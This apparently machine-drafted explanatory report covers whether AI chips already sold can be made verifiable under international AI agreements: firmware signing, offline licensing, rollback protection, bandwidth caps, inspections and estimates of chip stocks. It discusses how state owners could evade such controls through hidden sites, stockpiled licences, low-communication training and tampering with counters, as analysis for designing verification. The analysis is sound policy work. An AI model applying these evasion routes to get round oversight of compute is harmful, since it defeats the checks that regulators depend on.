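# AI chips already sold without verification features, and whether they can be made verifiable

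## How AI chips, firmware and verification work

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs are examples. Companies and governments have bought millions of them, and the most capable AI models need thousands at a time, so researchers who study international agreements on AI tend to start with the chips. A state that promises not to train a certain kind of model could, in principle, show that it is using its chips for something else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says chips suit this purpose because they are physical, countable and hard to copy, and because a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones.

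Nvidia and its competitors designed their existing chips for customers, with no such agreement in mind. Whether those chips can still be made verifiable depends on how they work and which of their parts can be changed after they leave the factory.

### The layers of an AI computer

From the inside out, an AI computer has these layers:

| Layer | What it is | What can change after sale |
|---|---|---|
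| Die | The piece of silicon with the arithmetic circuits, some read-only code and a few built-in keys | Circuits and read-only code stay as the factory made them |
| Board | The circuit board under the die, with its power regulators and the memory that stores firmware | The owner can swap or add parts, at some risk of damage |
| Firmware | Low-level software that starts the chip and controls how it operates | The vendor can issue a new version |
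| Driver | Software on the server's ordinary processor (CPU) that passes work to the chip | The owner can replace it at will |
| Server | A box with several accelerators (often eight), CPUs, network cards and power supplies | The owner can exchange most parts |
| Cluster | Many servers with fast links between them, working together | The owner can rewire it or put equipment on the cables |
| Data center | The building, with its power and cooling, that houses one or more clusters | Anyone with access can add meters, cameras or inspectors |

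The die matters most for what follows because the factory decides which keys, counters and read-only code it contains, and none can be added or removed later.

Firmware is more flexible. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. Many devices keep the same firmware all their lives, but AI servers receive updates. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists ten releases for one line of servers, the latest from July 2026. Separate update procedures cover the GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's accelerators), the power supplies, the network cards and the small management computer that lets technicians reach the server remotely. According to Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, updating the GPU tray takes about 11 minutes and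 updating the CPU tray takes 69 to 85 minutes.

A firmware update can also unlock a feature the buyer could not use on delivery. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, H100 owners wanted to turn on confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shield data and code in use from the machine's owner. They had firmware version 96.00.30, but the feature required 96.00.68. One owner got the newer version from its vendor. The chip already had the circuits for confidential computing, and firmware can put existing circuits to new use but cannot add new ones.

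Software can switch some stored settings on recent Nvidia chips, including confidential computing mode, without new firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

The driver runs on a CPU that the owner controls, so the owner can remove any rule written into the driver. The owner could also remove rules from firmware if the chip loaded any file it received, but code signing prevents this.

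### Code signing and the root of trust

Suppose a vendor wants to send new firmware to everyone who owns one of its chips. In *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) describe a developer who writes the code, a signer who guards the keys, and a receiving device that checks the signature. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which it never shares. The matching public key can only check signatures, so the vendor can build it into every chip.

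The signer first computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that comes out different if even one bit of the file changes. Then the signer applies the private key to the hash, and the result is the signature. Small numbers show how this works in RSA, a widely used signature system (leaving out some padding that real systems add):

- The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. The file's hash is 4.
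- The vendor computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
- The chip computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4. It also hashes the file itself and gets 4. The numbers match, so it loads the file.
- Now somebody alters the file on the way, and its hash becomes 5. The signature still yields 4. The chip refuses the file.

To get the altered file accepted, the forger needs the signature that goes with 5, which is 14, and the practical way to find it is to have the private key. The number 33 is so small that anyone can factor it into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out the private key, 7. The keys in the H100's boot process have about 925 digits, and no published method can factor a number of that size on existing computers.

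An H100 checks its firmware at every start. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a small security processor on the die starts as soon as the power comes on, before the driver loads, and runs code from read-only memory. The driver then sends it a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which in turn checks and starts the next piece. On the previous generation, Ampere, the driver had to manage several more stages.

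The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, and a forger can make a key pair as easily as a vendor can. The signature check is therefore useful only if the chip can compare the key it receives against a value that it already holds and nobody can overwrite. The chip does this with its root of trust, the key and logic fixed in hardware from which all later security checks on the device start. NIST's *roots of trust* includes the definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100's root of trust relies on keys that Nvidia fuses onto the GPU at manufacture. Attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its identity and the state of its firmware for a remote party to check, also starts from the root of trust.

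Firmware signatures already limit what owners can do with their hardware. In September 2014, Nvidia engineer Ritger told the volunteers behind Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia chips, that some functions of the newest generation would work only with firmware signed by Nvidia (*NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, 2014). Ritger called the restricted set "pretty small" and expected it to grow. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, one consequence was that Nouveau had no firmware for reclocking, which means changing the speed at which the chip runs. The chips had all the circuits they needed, but the owners' own software could not use them fully without Nvidia's signature.

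A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe to run. Cooper and colleagues list theft of the private key and the signing of malicious code among the threats to any code-signing system. In both cases, the signature check passes and the chip loads the file.

### Verification between rivals

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties follow the rules they agreed to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover runs the chips and claims to comply, and the verifier checks that claim. Under a treaty, the prover would be a government, responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear arsenals, or a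 third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The prover declares which large clusters it owns and what it does with them, and the verifier tests whether the declarations are true and complete. Responding to violations is a separate task, which the IAEA, for example, mostly leaves to states.

The verifier does not trust the prover, so a chip's security has to hold against the prover itself. The prover owns the building, employs the technicians, and can take a chip out of its server and open it in a laboratory with a state's budget. Commercial chip security is designed for weaker opponents, such as a hacker or a prying cloud provider. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing covers. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center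 for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the same point about commercial security features generally.

The prover also distrusts the verifier. The prover's declarations would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and data, which are among the most valuable things an AI company has. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) see verification as valuable because it would give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. But no government will accept a check that hands its companies' weights, code and data to a competitor.

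A cheat also gets to choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations in declared data centers but only 20% of hidden data centers, a rational violator builds a hidden one, and the figure for the whole arrangement is about 20%. (This ignores the option of cheating a little in several places at once.)

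### Four things to verify

"Verifying a chip" can mean at least four different things, and people who disagree about whether old chips are verifiable are often using different meanings.

The least demanding thing to verify is that a chip exists and has a known owner. A registry of serial numbers can record this, and an inspector can confirm it by counting the chips, even if they are switched off. CNAS considers ownership records and some form of inspection necessary even for chips with good built-in security.

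Location is harder to verify because chips move. An inspection shows where a chip was only on the day of the visit. To establish where it is on other days without posting a guard, the verifier needs a response that only that chip could have sent. The chip must therefore have power and a network connection, and it must hold a secret key that its owner cannot copy into another device.

Agreements often depend on how much the chips compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to set a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold is stated either as a total number of operations or as operations per second. Knowing that chips exist and where they are gives only an upper limit on how much they have computed. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training, so 10,000 of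 them running for 90 days could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, a fairly ordinary rate for a training run, they would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵, and if they were switched off, they would perform none. To tell these cases apart, either the chip must keep a count of its own work that the owner can neither reset nor switch off, or someone must estimate the work from outside, for instance with a power meter.

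The hardest question to answer is what the chip computes. The same 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could train a forbidden model or answer questions for the users of a permitted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, depends on this distinction because its articles ban large-scale training while its notes accept running existing AI services as a legitimate use of existing chips. To distinguish the two uses, the verifier needs evidence of the programs, data and models involved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* covers one scheme in which the prover saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data went in, and the verifier later repeats parts of the run to check that the results agree. A chip that supplies such evidence itself must log its activity accurately, even though its owner has a strong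 incentive to falsify the log, and must do so without exposing the owner's secrets. Equipment around the chip, such as a network tap that copies the traffic on a data-center link, could do part of this work.

A verifier can also check how much computing a cluster did against the jobs declared for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) defines the prover's task as showing that no undeclared workloads ran on a cluster, which is hard to prove directly. But if trustworthy counters record 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the declared jobs, once checked, account for all of them, the cluster can't also have run a large secret job. If the counters record 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the declared jobs are the same, the prover has to explain the other 1.9 × 10²⁵.

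### Legacy stock, and two meanings of "unchecked"

The cut-off date is the date from which every new chip carries the verification features that an agreement requires. The legacy stock is every AI chip sold before that date. If an agreement sets the cut-off date in 2029, even an advanced chip sold in 2028 belongs to the legacy stock. The cut-off date may well be some years away, and the legacy stock will keep growing until then. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and to install on a sufficient fraction of the world's computing power.

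A chip in that stock is unmonitored if no one is checking it, and unverifiable if no one could check it, even with the owner's cooperation and the best equipment available. No international agreement to monitor AI chips is in operation, so nearly all of them are unmonitored in that sense. How many are unverifiable is a technical question that is much harder to answer. Under the draft treaty, chips that inspectors can check may keep running under supervision. Chips that no method can check with sufficient assurance must be switched off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off.

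The answer also depends on which of the four things one wants to verify. If an accelerator from 2020 is in a declared data center, an inspector can already read its serial number and use its power consumption to make a rough estimate of how hard it is working. But it may be impossible to tell from the chip alone what it computes, and that might remain so until someone retrofits it, which means making it verifiable after sale through software, firmware or equipment around it.

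## The argument that chips already sold will defeat a later agreement

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Any agreement that used such tools would arrive in a world that already has millions of AI chips. According to one argument, those chips are enough to defeat it. People rarely write the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

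1. Companies have sold very many capable AI chips without agreed verification features.
2. No one can make those chips verifiable afterwards.
3. The chips stay useful for years.
4. Their owners could keep enough of them outside monitoring to break a rule.

If all four are true, an agreement that relies on features built into chips will fail even if every new chip complies with it.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

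Hardware-enabled mechanisms are security features, in or around AI chips, that can verify or enforce rules about how people use the chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay that forecasts when such mechanisms could be ready, lists "Legacy Compute" among the main challenges because existing hardware must be replaced or retrofitted, "which becomes more difficult over time as more hardware is ..." The essay also considers a future in which nobody works seriously on the mechanisms for several years, and chips without them become so numerous that wide deployment of tamper-proof hardware is no longer feasible.

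The essay makes most of the four-premise argument but does not draw its conclusion. Its author suggests updating firmware, retrofitting chips, replacing those at major data centers, banning production of more chips without the mechanisms and, at great expense, scrapping the old ones. The author estimates that tamper-proof hardware could be in wide use around 2032 to 2037, and that retrofitted hardware that reveals tampering, combined with occasional on-site inspections, could be in use around 2029 to 2033. Both ranges assume ample funding and help from chip makers, which the author does not expect right away.

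Whether old chips become harder to retrofit as their number grows depends on the method. A vendor can send the same firmware file to 20 million chips about as easily as to 2 million, but if technicians have to install equipment server by server, ten times as many chips means roughly ten times the work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives another reason to worry about delay. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip counters of computing work, are also the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If chip makers began in January 2027, the first chips with these features would go on sale between mid-2028 and early 2031, and the stock of chips without them would keep growing until then. But the paper puts more emphasis on a different deadline,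 the point when a few companies no longer make nearly all advanced chips. The four-year estimate for deployment also seems to assume that new chips will provide most of the world's computing power by then, so anyone who accepts it has less reason to think that old chips will matter for long.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) disputes the premise that old chips can't be made verifiable. It argues that hardware-enabled mechanisms don't necessarily require new chip designs. Changes to firmware or drivers may be enough, using features that chips already have, such as signature checks at startup. This is still uncertain, and the paper, which came out of an August 2024 workshop, lists protection against physical attacks by states as an open problem. It also warns that research cannot wait until governments ask for the mechanisms,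 because getting changes into commercial production takes so long.

None of these three works endorses the whole argument. Much of the disagreement is about how secure a retrofit has to be. A firmware update that reports a chip's location might be good enough to catch a smuggler who wants to resell the chip, but not a government that can open the chip in a laboratory. So retrofits could help with export controls even if old chips are unverifiable under a treaty between rivals.

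### Why the argument needs all four premises

If any of the premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. If companies had sold only a few thousand capable chips, governments could buy them back. If engineers can retrofit the old chips, those chips will become verifiable after a delay. If old chips were useless after a year or two, the parties could sign an agreement that left them unverified and wait for them to become obsolete. If every unverifiable chip were in a building that inspectors could enter at any time, its owner would have nowhere to run a forbidden job, however powerful the chip was.

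The premises also all have to be true of the same chips. A violator needs chips that are capable, still working, impossible to retrofit and hidden.

An example with invented percentages shows how much this matters. At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI chips was roughly equivalent to 20 million H100s. Suppose that 30% of these chips can't be retrofitted, that half of those are still in service when the agreement takes effect, and that owners keep 2% of the ones still in service outside monitoring. The unmonitored chips would be equivalent to 60,000 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

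So a small leftover can still be enough for a serious violation. But halving any one of the percentages halves the leftover, which means that an agreement can make progress with partial retrofits and partial monitoring, without perfecting either. (The multiplication treats the percentages as independent, and they probably aren't. Somebody who plans to cheat will try to hide exactly the chips that can't be retrofitted, which makes the leftover larger.)

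How many unmonitored chips would defeat a rule also depends on what the rule forbids. A rule against the very largest training runs can still work when thousands of chips are unmonitored, as long as their owners can't bring enough of them together. But if the rule forbids running a particular dangerous model, and that model fits on one server, a single unmonitored server might be enough to break it.

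### Agreements that rely on inspectors

The argument applies to agreements that depend on features in the chips, and is much weaker against one that depends on inspectors and on monitoring whole facilities. The draft treaty on superintelligence partly takes this second approach. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off whatever firmware it contains.

Some facility-level monitoring is possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives its highest feasibility rating to the billing and usage records that cloud providers already keep. These records show which types of accelerators a customer used, for how many hours, and how much power they drew. The paper also describes power meters as ready for coarse detection of large AI workloads. In cooperative settings, machine-learning software has reached 95% accuracy in recognising AI training from data such as power and network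 use.

A violator could exploit weaknesses in these methods. A cloud provider's records don't cover chips that a company runs in its own building. No one has systematically tested the recognition software against an owner who disguises training as something else. Power meters alone can't distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation, and no one has published figures on how often they would raise a false alarm.

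Still, a large secret cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading developer training its most capable systems on more than 100,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data center as a whole draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the site would need about 140 megawatts. Older chips would make a secret site easier to find because they need more power for the same computation. A violator using A100s, the previous generation, would need about 317,000 of them to match the H100s' rated performance, and the site would draw about 250 megawatts.

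A few companies own most of the stock, which also helps inspectors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two governments that would matter most to an agreement therefore have about four-fifths of this computing power on their territory.

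But those few owners have many buildings. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest sites, operating or under construction, have computing power equal to about 12 million H100s, or 27% of what companies have deployed worldwide. Inspectors who visited only those sites would miss most of the computing power.

Legacy chips still pose one special problem for inspectors, because they would keep running if somebody moved them to a secret site. A future chip could use offline licensing, working only while it holds a valid, time-limited licence signed by an authority. At a secret site, it would stop working when the licence ran out, even if inspectors never found it. If an agreement relies on inspectors, the argument therefore applies only to the legacy chips they never find.

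### How many chips companies have sold

The premise about past sales is the easiest of the four to test. No agreement is in force, so every AI chip sold so far lacks agreed verification features. Whether "very many capable" chips have been sold is a matter of counting. The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its overview *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia sold about half of them.

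Counting chips gives a weak chip the same weight as a powerful one, so Epoch AI also converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of those chips the designer has sold. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses specifications on paper, so a chip with slow memory or slow links to its neighbours can perform worse in practice than its H100-equivalent figure suggests.

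Measured this way, the stock was also about 20 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites that total from Epoch AI and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of it, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad through the cloud. The two totals match by coincidence. Millions of chips are much weaker than an H100, and Nvidia's newest ones are more than twice as powerful.

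The table shows how much each designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and how Epoch AI estimates each designer's sales.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share | Basis of Epoch AI's sales estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | Google's spending on TPUs (through its supplier Broadcom) divided by an estimated price |
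| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | Revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | An Amazon disclosure, the size of known data centers, analysts' estimates |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | Analysts' estimates |

Nvidia's share of that quarter is close to its share of the whole stock, which Epoch AI puts at over 66%.

Until 2026, Google's AI chips, called TPUs, were "sold" mainly in the sense that Broadcom supplied them to Google. Google kept nearly all of them in its own data centers and rented some out through its cloud, so more than a fifth of new computing power was going to a single owner that any inspector could find. In 2026, outside customers such as Anthropic began buying TPUs.

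A chip's generation also matters, because newer chips have more built-in security features that a retrofit could use. The next table combines Epoch AI's January 2026 dataset, *AI chip production*, with the Nvidia totals in Epoch AI's description of its methods. The rows cover different periods, so they don't add up to the world total.

| Chips | Period of sales | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
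| Nvidia A100 and A800 (Ampere) | 2022–2023 | 1.0 million | 0.3 million |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Late 2022 to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
| Nvidia H20 (a weaker Hopper chip for China) | 2024 | 0.96 million | 0.14 million |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 to October 2025 | 2.5 million | About 6.4 million |
| Google TPU v5e | Late 2022 to 2024 | 2.3 million | 0.45 million |
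| Google TPU v5p and v6e | Late 2023 to 2024 | 0.75 million | 0.45 million |

The Blackwell figure assumes 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, which follows from Nvidia's specifications.

Most of the computing power is in recent chips. Within about a year of their launch, Blackwell chips had overtaken the entire Hopper generation. Ampere chips are the oldest Nvidia chips in the table and have the fewest security features to work with, but those sold since 2022 make up less than 2% of the world total. The stock is therefore not nearly worn out, but it is easier to retrofit than an older stock would be. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so a retrofit for Hopper and Blackwell would have covered nearly all the computing power Nvidia had sold by then.

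### How far to trust the numbers

Companies rarely publish sales figures for individual chips, so Epoch AI has to infer most of them. It estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the Hopper generation, which comes to 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000. An error of a few thousand dollars in the assumed price can change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips.

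Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. He was counting each Blackwell die as a GPU, and each chip contains two dies, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low and its Hopper estimate slightly too high, but its total of 6.84 million is within 3% of Nvidia's 7 million.

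The other designers have disclosed less. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon, and its dataset notes call the ranges for Huawei "relatively unprincipled."

The count starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, so it misses earlier chips. It also omits gaming chips, which some people use for AI. But it includes chips that are still waiting to be installed and chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI thinks retirements make little difference so far, because most of the chips are new.

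The premise still holds. Even if the true total at the end of 2025 was only two-thirds of the estimate, companies had sold the equivalent of 13 million H100s.

### The stock in 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, using Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025. Adding the 4.5 million that the five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025 brings the total to about 20 million. It tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so it must have been around 6.7 million at the end of 2024.

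Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the next three quarters, bringing the stock to about 42 million by the end of September 2026. If quarterly sales had stayed flat after 2025, the stock would have reached about 34 million.

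Other evidence favours the higher figure. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100-equivalents (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). That is twice what Google's chips contributed three quarters earlier. Liang's figures also imply a large stock, because if 12 million H100-equivalents are 27% of the total, the total is 44 million. But the 12 million includes data centers still under construction, so 44 million is probably too high.

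This growth makes monitoring more demanding. Suppose a violator needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, the scale O'Gara and colleagues associate with leading developers. That was 1.5% of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2024, so monitors would have had to account for 98.5% of the stock to leave too little for a violation. A year later, they would have had to account for 99.5%. With a stock of 42 million H100-equivalents, the share would rise to almost 99.8%.

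## Adding rules to existing chips by firmware update

A firmware update is the easiest retrofit to repeat across tens of millions of chips. The most detailed proposal for adding rules this way is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working when its signed licence runs out. The chip can check the licence without a network connection.

CNAS and the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, both described such licences in January 2024. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates to exported chips and moving to better-protected hardware later. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out the simplest version that existing chips might be able to run. The design was meant to enforce US export controls by making stolen and smuggled chips useless, but a treaty could use the same mechanism.

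### How a licence works

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small signed file that contains the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a normal speed for an H100, the licence would last almost seven days.

To get licences, the owner collects the IDs of its chips and sends them to a regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator can also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for. If it approves the application, it signs one or more licences for each chip with its private key. The chip maker could deliver the licences from its existing servers, but Petrie thinks the company should not decide who gets them, because it would have a conflict of interest.

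The chip then follows these steps:

1. At every start, after the usual signature check on its firmware, the chip looks for an unused licence. The chip ID must match its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must make sense (a negative number doesn't), and the signature must be the regulator's. The regulator's public key is inside the firmware file, so the chip maker's signature on that file protects it.
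2. If the chip finds no valid licence, it sends an error message and does no computing.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

If a chip has used up licence number 8 and its owner loads that licence again, the chip rejects it because the number is no higher than the last one. The chip also rejects a licence issued for another chip, because the ID is wrong. If the owner edits the ID or the allowance, the signature no longer matches and the chip rejects that licence too.

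The regulator can switch a chip off without sending it a command, by no longer issuing licences, so that the chip halts when its allowance runs out. In RAND's version, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a chip without a licence would instead fall back to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 such chips would do the work of 100. A commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, where customers buy licences to unlock functions of Intel chips.

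The more licences an owner has saved up, the longer it takes the regulator to stop a chip. Petrie would let chips store several, so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt legitimate work. But an owner with a fresh one-week licence and four in reserve could keep using a chip for five weeks. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, more than the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

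The meter could count other things, such as arithmetic operations or energy. Petrie chose clock cycles because all AI chips can count them, and because a chip probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. The disadvantage is that cycles measure time rather than work, so a chip that is switched on but idle uses up its allowance at about the same rate as one that is training a model.

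### The three hardware features it needs

Firmware can't provide its own protection, so the design depends on three features that the chip must already have.

The most basic is firmware verification, the signature check described earlier. Without it, the owner could load firmware with the licence check removed.

The chip also needs rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling older firmware. Firmware that Nvidia released before any licensing scheme will always have a valid Nvidia signature, so a chip that checked only the signature would accept it. With rollback protection, the chip also stores a minimum version number that can only increase. If version 20 introduces licensing, installing it raises the minimum to 20, and the chip then rejects version 19 even though its signature is valid.

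If version 20 turns out to have a security hole, the vendor can fix it in version 21 and raise the minimum again, but only on chips whose owners install version 21. An owner who stays on version 20 can exploit the hole indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants outside researchers to test the firmware before release and suggests paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

The third feature is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and can't be rewritten by the owner. The chip needs it to record which licences it has used. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could save a copy, use a licence, restore the copy and use the same licence again. The chip's ID must also be stored where the owner can't change it, or the owner could use one licence on thousands of chips.

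This memory is usually a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but nobody can restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them to spare. If each licence uses up one fuse and the chip has 100 spare fuses, licences must last an average of 18 days to cover five years. With 50 fuses, they must last 36 days, which makes the regulator's off-switch slower. Restarts use up fuses faster, because in the basic design a chip loses the rest of its licence when the power goes off. A chip that restarted every week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years.

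Petrie offers an alternative for chips with too little secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence for that number only. Old licences don't work after a restart because the number has changed, so the chip doesn't need to keep a record of them. But every restart requires exchanging messages with the regulator, which is inconvenient for a data center that keeps its chips off the internet.

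### Whether existing chips have these features

Chip makers publish little about their security features. Petrie's case that the H100 has all three relies on a short passage in an Nvidia product brief from March 2024, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation for the H100 NVL, one version of the chip. The brief does not mention secure memory as such, but Petrie reasonably infers it, because rollback protection can't work unless the chip stores the minimum version number somewhere safe. It is unknown how much of that memory is free.

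Other Nvidia documents suggest that these features extend beyond the NVL. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same signature check for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and add that hardware prevents changes to the firmware after it has loaded. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that owners who use its confidential computing features are "not supported" in returning to release 1.7.1 or earlier of the Hopper server firmware once they have 1.8.0. This is weaker evidence for rollback protection, because "not supported" could mean that the hardware blocks the older version or only that Nvidia won't help anyone who installs it.

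Some older chips may also be able to run licensing firmware. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-center GPUs since the Volta generation, released in 2017. In the Ampere generation, a shortage of an external security chip led it to sell some A100s and other cards without that chip. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards kept signature checks and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. They might therefore still be able to run licensing firmware, although their owners would find it harder to prove remotely that they had installed it.

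All of this evidence concerns Nvidia. Engineers would have to check separately whether chips designed by Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have the same three features.

### What firmware could control

A licence limits how long a chip can run. Firmware might also be able to limit how fast chips exchange data, which would make large training runs harder. Chips training a model together repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections that each chip has calculated for the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of gradients at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. One proposal would cap traffic leaving an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte per second, so each exchange would take more than three minutes. Answering users' questions requires much less data transfer. A group of chips producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at four bytes each, would send out only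 0.4 megabytes per second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes bandwidth limits as especially promising. Its example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors would have to monitor the equipment but would not need to read the owner's code.

Training methods that need less communication are making bandwidth limits less effective. If the chips exchange corrections once every 5,000 seconds instead of at every step, a 200-second exchange adds only 4% to the training time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative and found no analysis of what limit would stop the largest training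 runs without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

Firmware could also report how much a chip has worked. The H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic on its links and power use. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest basis for metering against a determined owner, because firmware interfaces give access to them. They are more useful when the owner cooperates.

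Even perfect counters would not reveal what a computation is for. O'Gara and colleagues list what each kind of counter can indicate, and heavy traffic between chips, for example, may come either from training a model or from running a large one across several chips. Adding more counters narrows the possibilities, but none of them records whether the agreement forbids the model. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes a scheme that leaves some judgments to people. The chip enforces a budget from moment to moment, while people decide at longer intervals whether to grant another one. In deciding, they consider whether the chip's work caused harm, which hardware can't determine.

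Firmware can still help enforce a rule about what chips compute if auditors check what was computed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest renewing a chip's licence only after auditors have received evidence that its recent work followed the rules. With 30-day licences, an owner who broke the rules or refused to supply evidence could keep using the chip for at most 30 days, plus the term of any licences held in reserve. Both parts are needed because verification software can't stop an owner from running something else, and a licence contains no information about what the chip did.

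### Getting owners to install it

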